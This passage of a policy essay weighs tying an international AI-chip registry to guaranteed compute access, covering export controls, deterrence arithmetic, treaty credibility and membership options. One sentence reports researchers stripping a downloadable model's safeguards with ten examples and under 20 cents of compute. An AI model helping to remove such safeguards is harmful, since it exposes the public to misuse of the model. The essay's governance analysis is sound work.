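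According to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), the agreement's purposes include making AI available to all. Like Article IV of the nuclear treaty, this gives members a principle to appeal to but does not entitle them to a specific amount of access.

China made its concrete offer in a speech the day after the signing. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). If about 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each would get seven or eight a year. Xi also promised AI application centers with six regional groups, including the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The offer included no chips or computing time.

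Chinese companies also provide models that anyone can download. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would lack traction without them. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a user has downloaded, so access to it is in one respect more secure than access to an American model over a network. But Moonshot has not promised to make its next model downloadable.

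Running a downloaded model also requires chips. At 8 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 20 H200s, which cost about $600,000. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would halve the number of chips needed. An Indonesian company can download the model for free, but since November, a seller has needed a US license to supply the company with H200s, and China has too few chips of its own to offer much of a substitute.

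## Should a registry be tied to guaranteed access?

A registry could exist without any promise of computing power, and governments could promise computing power without a registry. The case for combining them rests on five claims:

1. Controls by one country leave gaps and cause resentment.
2. Other states will accept checks on their chips only if they get something in return.
3. Dependable access to computing power is worth enough to persuade them.
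4. Checks can be good enough to deter serious diversion.
5. The states that supply chips can bind themselves to keep their promise.

Tying a registry to guaranteed access makes sense only if all five claims are true. If states would accept checks without getting anything in return, for example, the guarantee would be unnecessary. The claim that suppliers can bind themselves is the hardest to defend.

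### Gaps and resentment

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the US controls rely on abilities they do not provide: verifying who is using a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that people who lose legal access may turn to informal channels or to suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody audits them. Gomes supports this with smuggling cases and the spread of downloadable models, but does not measure how much activity moves to these alternatives.

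Governments have shown some irritation at the new BIS rule. On November 16, 2026, the day BIS announced it, Singapore described itself as "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" and said it was discussing the details with US authorities (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objected that the United States had never explained why it grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs. BIS had given the same general reason, a risk of diversion, for all five countries. The newsletter suspected that the real cause was a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data center.

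Supporters of unilateral controls see the gaps as a reason for better enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald describe checks that could start within about a year and would rely mostly on companies, since BIS has few staff. Resentment has also done Washington little harm so far, because Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia all responded to the November rule by promising to cooperate.

But their cooperation has limits. None of the three has offered to let international inspectors into its data centers, and American officials cannot search a warehouse in Johor without Malaysia's permission. These limits give Washington a good reason to seek agreements with other governments, but there is still little evidence that resentment weakens the controls.

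### Why a state would accept checks

States may worry that international inspections would expose their secrets to adversaries, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) acknowledges. The paper suggests making access to AI technology or computing resources conditional on participation. Other international security agreements often offer clear benefits to persuade states to join or stay, according to a comparison in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

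The threat of losing chips can also lead to monitoring, and buyers that need chips will apparently accept a good deal of it. Malaysia was considering a law to monitor its data centers before anyone had promised it chips, and Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for foreign neoclouds without guaranteeing them any supply. But these are checks by a country's own government or by a supplier, and an international inspectorate would ask for more.

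Threats and rewards of this kind don't work on the United States, which already has most of the world's AI computing power. Gomes argues that leading states would still gain from a common standard, because the alternative is a patchwork of national rules. Nearly 200 countries adopted shared aviation standards for a similar reason. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that sharing AI resources may appeal to leading states that want more of the world market.

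Those are better reasons for Nvidia to support a registry than for the US military to open its data centers to checks. The US government would gain more directly from learning where exported chips end up. It could try to get that information without accepting checks at home, but other members would then have to trust American reports about most of the world's chips.

### Who would value the promise

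*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), named Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose AI plans depended on getting more computing power. These countries have money and electricity, or investors who will supply both, so a dependable right to buy chips would be valuable to them.

A right to buy chips is worth very little in a country without reliable electricity. Similar promises have often disappointed poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* gives the example of countries that supply genetic material for research abroad but usually receive no benefits, such as pandemic-related products, in return. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists inclusive growth and technological self-determination among the main reasons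 people give for sharing AI's benefits. A right to buy chips would do little for either in the poorest countries.

This matters less if the purpose is to prevent diversion, because a country with few chips has little for inspectors to check. Known smuggling routes run through countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, where a purchase right could change behavior. But most of the benefit would then go to countries already ahead of their neighbors. Governments that also want to help the poorest countries would need to pay for cloud time separately.

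### An illustration: when compliance pays

This example uses invented numbers to show how the value of access affects the checks a registry needs. Suppose a state values access at A, loses c by being checked, and would gain d by secretly diverting chips. A state that complies ends up with A − c.

Assume that a cheating state avoids the cost of the checks. It gets A + d if it keeps its access and nothing if it loses it. If p is the probability that inspectors catch the state and suppliers cut it off, cheating is worth (1 − p)(A + d) on average. Compliance pays if A − c is at least that much, which means:

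p ≥ (c + d) / (A + d)

With A = 10, c = 1 and d = 2, p must reach 3/12, or 25 percent. If members expect suppliers to keep their promise only half the time, the expected value of access falls to 5 and p must reach 3/7, or about 43 percent. The table shows the effect of other changes.

| Situation | Calculation | Required p |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |
| A cheating state still bears the cost of checks | 2 ÷ 12 | 17% |
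| A compliant state has a 10% risk of losing access by mistake | 4 ÷ 12 | 33% |
| Members expect suppliers to keep the promise half the time | 3 ÷ 7 | 43% |
| A state that loses access can replace 6 of the 10 elsewhere | 3 ÷ 6 | 50% |
| Diversion is worth 10 instead of 2 | 11 ÷ 20 | 55% |

An unreliable promise of access therefore makes more inspections necessary. If 1 percent of a country's registered chips are missing, 29 random checks have a 25 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Raising that chance to 43 percent takes 56 checks.

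Finding a missing chip is also only one part of p. If inspectors detect a diversion 60 percent of the time, members then agree on who was responsible 70 percent of the time, and suppliers act on that finding 60 percent of the time, the combined probability is only about 25 percent. Members might hesitate to punish a large or friendly country, as the nuclear suppliers' exemption for India suggests.

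The model treats a state as a single decision-maker, but companies carried out the diversions alleged so far, so a government could lose access over something it knew nothing about. The model also covers only one decision, not what happens after a state loses access. At that point the state has no further reason to admit inspectors, so the penalty could end the checks just when other members most want them.

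Milder penalties would avoid some of these problems. Gomes proposes starting with corrective measures and closer monitoring, followed by suspension and, for serious or repeated violations, referral to a multilateral body. In the example, if a state that is caught keeps half the value of its access, the required p rises from 25 to 43 percent. But members may be much more willing to impose a partial penalty, which would raise the actual p.

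### How good the checks need to be

Skeptics can reasonably object that nobody yet has a proven way to tell from outside whether a chip is training a forbidden model. This is a serious problem for Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which would make chip imports depend on how a country regulates frontier AI. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development.

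A guarantee could begin with conditions that inspectors can already check fairly well, such as whether a chip is in the right country and still with its registered owner. In the illustration, a one-in-four chance of detection and punishment is enough, so the checks do not have to catch every thief. Avellar and Grunewald expect that the methods they recommend for export controls could later help monitor international agreements.

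A limited guarantee of this kind would help prevent smuggling, but it would not show whether anyone was developing AI safely. If access also depended on safety conditions that inspectors could not yet test, members would have to either accept unverified claims or cut countries off on suspicion.

### Would Washington bind itself?

The US government uses access to chips as a bargaining tool. It can reward one country, pressure another and revise its decisions as circumstances change. A guarantee would take away some of that freedom, and statements from 2026 suggest that the Trump administration values it highly. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in frontier AI development in September because America had to stay ahead of China. His science adviser has also opposed global governance of AI, although neither man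 was talking about access guarantees.

The United States would also benefit from giving up some discretion over chip exports. The Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program in March 2026. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes American policy as tightening chip reviews while exporting technology and security standards in complete packages. A country choosing a supplier for the next decade has more reason to accept an American package, and its security conditions, if it can rely on deliveries.

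A Malaysian buyer has reason for doubt because the US rules that apply to it have changed repeatedly since January 2025. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the United States issued the November 2026 rule just as Trump was leaving for a trip that included a meeting with Xi. The timing may have been a coincidence, but it makes it harder for other governments to tell a lasting security policy from a bargaining position.

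Gomes is more hopeful, arguing that the Diffusion Rule and an August 2025 arrangement both show that Washington is willing to attach conditions to access. The arrangement let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Gomes is right about that willingness, but a buyer also needs to know that the conditions won't change after it has built its data center.

The changes in US rules therefore give buyers more reason to want a binding promise of access, but also make them less likely to believe one from the United States. Even a small annual risk adds up over the life of a data center. A buyer who thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that Washington will withdraw its promise would give that promise a 59 percent chance of lasting five years. At 20 percent a year, the chance falls to 33 percent.

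A treaty would help, but perhaps less than its supporters hope. It would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which is difficult to get. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without returning to the Senate, and under American law, Congress can override a treaty with a later statute. India's loss of American reactor fuel shows that a written 30-year commitment may not survive a change in the law.

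The United States could make its promise of access harder to break by issuing five-year licenses that it could revoke only for listed reasons, and only after independent inspectors had reported a violation. This would still be risky, because a friendly government can become hostile within five years, but the United States could limit the risk by keeping the guaranteed quantities small at first.

Some proposals would build the commitment into the chips. Gomes takes up an idea from Sastry and colleagues that a restriction would take effect only after several parties had signed it cryptographically. Some nuclear weapons similarly require more than one authorized person to activate them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring several major states to approve any rule the chips enforce.

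This would prevent Washington from shutting down a foreign data center on its own, but Washington could still refuse to sell future chips. An off-switch may also deter buyers. Gomes cites researcher Lennart Heim's warning that even allies might avoid chips that someone else could disable remotely.

A broad guarantee with an outside judge therefore seems very unlikely under the present administration. Fixed-term licenses for a few importing countries would require less from the US government and would show whether buyers accept more inspection in return for more certain access.

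### Could guaranteed supply spread dangerous capability?

A guarantee would give more countries the means to train powerful models. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H200s could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, more than ten times the training limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a training run of that size at the end of 2028 could match one of about 4.5 × 10^26 operations today, roughly half the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. A guaranteed amount of compute that looks modest now could therefore support much more capable models later, if recipients learn the best methods.

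Scher and colleagues would ban frontier training altogether. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is the furthest from guaranteed access, since its registry is part of a system for stopping large training runs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines restriction and reward. Only members could own chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and the treaty's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* calls the ability to hold such chips a "positive incentive to join".

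Gomes thinks restricting access misses much of the danger, because people can download capable models and cheaply remove their safeguards. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers did this with ten training examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing. Withholding 1,000 chips from Malaysia does little to prevent that kind of misuse, though it does more to stop people from training new frontier models or running harmful ones on a large scale.

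A guarantee could cover cloud services or the chips themselves. Suppliers can cut off cloud time but cannot easily recover chips they have sold, so those worried about proliferation should prefer to guarantee cloud services, while buyers worried about being cut off will prefer to own the chips. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from the University of Oxford, tries to reconcile these aims by combining technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. But a supplier could also use its power over access to punish users who disobey it, so governments would still have to agree on who decides when to cut someone off.

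### A hierarchy of states

Belfield expects some countries to see the Secure Chips Agreement as unfair and arrogant. He thinks Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent limits on their imports. Bernabei and colleagues also expect France, South Korea and Singapore to hesitate before joining an American-led system that could hold back their AI industries.

Belfield replies that the existing controls already affect the whole world and that an agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to gain access. A published standard would be fairer than the current unpublished one, but it can still favor the countries that wrote it. A wealthy ally with a large regulator could meet it easily, while a poorer country that had never misused a chip might fail for lack of staff.

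Critics of the present system want more say in the rules as well as access to chips. T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, called for a G20 agreement on computing power to reduce unilateral decisions. Gomes proposes that regional bodies, under organizations such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, carry out inspections and settle disputes. Local control would make inspections more acceptable, but a regional body might protect its own members, so other states would want the right to repeat some of its inspections.

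Inspections of the leading states would do even more to reduce the inequality. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that verification could let smaller countries trust what powerful ones promise about their use of AI. It also warns that a global system for controlling computing power could be badly abused, and says its proposal assumes AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. Governments that do not share this assumption will find intrusive inspections much harder to justify.

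### How long the leverage will last

A promise of American chips is worth less to a country that can buy good ones from China. But Huawei and its suppliers cannot yet replace Nvidia at scale, so the United States and its partners still have considerable leverage. Belfield thinks this leverage will last, because competitors would need decades and trillions of dollars to reproduce the supply chain.

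CSIS warned that the Diffusion Rule might encourage an alternative set of AI technologies led by China, which the rule was meant to prevent. According to Hsiao, Xi proposed a China-led open-source AI network for developing countries at the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) reports that many observers fear competing technology blocs will make international coordination harder.

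In the illustration, cheating becomes harder to deter as alternatives improve. If a state that loses access could replace 6 of the 10 units of value elsewhere, the probability of detection and punishment needed to deter it rises to 50 percent. If it could replace 9, it would gain nothing by joining, and only certain punishment would deter it from cheating, even though the access itself would still be worth more than the alternatives.

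Bernabei and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency came into existence 11 years after the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material. At the same pace, talks that began in 2027 would produce a working agency in 2038, when China may have plenty of chips to sell. This possible delay is an argument for starting soon. A smaller agreement could take effect much earlier.

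### Three possible memberships

Belfield expects an agency made up of US allies, without China. Because so few countries control the chip supply chain, a small group could impose conditions on everyone else. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a similar "club approach", in which access to the best chips depends on following the club's rules. Allies could agree fairly quickly, but their group would leave out several of the countries through which smugglers have allegedly shipped chips.

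Adding the main chip-importing countries would address that problem, and they would benefit most from a guarantee. The closest existing group is Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains. In June 2026, the State Department announced new initiatives to expand it, according to Combs's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). By mid-November, the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration that set up five working groups but introduced no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

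Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that the plans include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but questions how the partners will finance and monitor them. The group could test a shared register of chip shipments, but so far it has not offered an international inspectorate or guaranteed access.

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the agreement together, because if only one slowed down, the other would be able to catch up. Behrens and colleagues also consider China's participation necessary for coherent international action. A registry covering only those two countries would include about 82 percent of the world's AI computing power. But Hsiao reports that even the executive who proposed pacing frontier development concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be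 achievable. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will does not yet exist.

Access to chips may also be a weak incentive for Beijing, which has been limiting chip imports. Beijing might value an end to the controls on chipmaking equipment much more, but that would be the hardest concession for Washington to make.

| Members | Closest proposal or group | What it could achieve | Main obstacle |
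|---|---|---|---|
| US allies | Belfield | Common conditions on most of the world's advanced chips | Leaves out known smuggling routes |
| Allies and chip importers | Pax Silica | Records and inspections where exported chips go | Importers need a promise that Washington has not made |
| The United States, China and others | Scher and colleagues | Checks on both leading AI powers | Rivalry, fear of espionage and little political will |

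Which countries need to join depends on the agreement's purpose. Importing countries matter most for tracing diverted chips, while an agreement to limit frontier AI would accomplish little without China. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a joint international AI project, recommends an early promise that all countries can join. A smaller chip agreement could make the same promise, which would give countries outside it a reason to prepare for membership instead of building a rival system.

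### The alternatives

Supporters of stricter unilateral controls include John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, and the sponsors of the Chip Security Act. The United States can tighten its own rules within months, without negotiating a treaty or promising anyone chips. Unilateral controls are the best option if the main goal is to keep chips from China over the next few years. They are much less suited to verifying how other countries develop AI, because those countries would have to trust American inspectors and would get no comparable information about American data centers.

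Nvidia has argued for freer sales and opposed the Diffusion Rule. Fedasiuk would also sell widely, except to China. More sales would spread access faster than an international agency could, and would make American technology harder to replace. But selling to almost everyone except China makes diversion easier unless sellers keep track of the chips. A registry is therefore compatible with freer sales, and could make governments more comfortable with larger exports.

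Behrens and colleagues propose a registry that doesn't guarantee anyone access to computing power. Chipmakers and governments could start one by requiring buyers to report their chips, without waiting for the US government to give up any discretion. Buyers would comply as long as they needed the chips, although some would probably report as little as possible. States with other suppliers could refuse.

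A registry without guarantees would also help show whether guarantees are necessary. If importing countries reported accurately and admitted inspectors for several years, suppliers would not need to offer guaranteed chips in return for their cooperation. If they refused, suppliers could offer a few of them fixed-term access and see whether that changed their minds.
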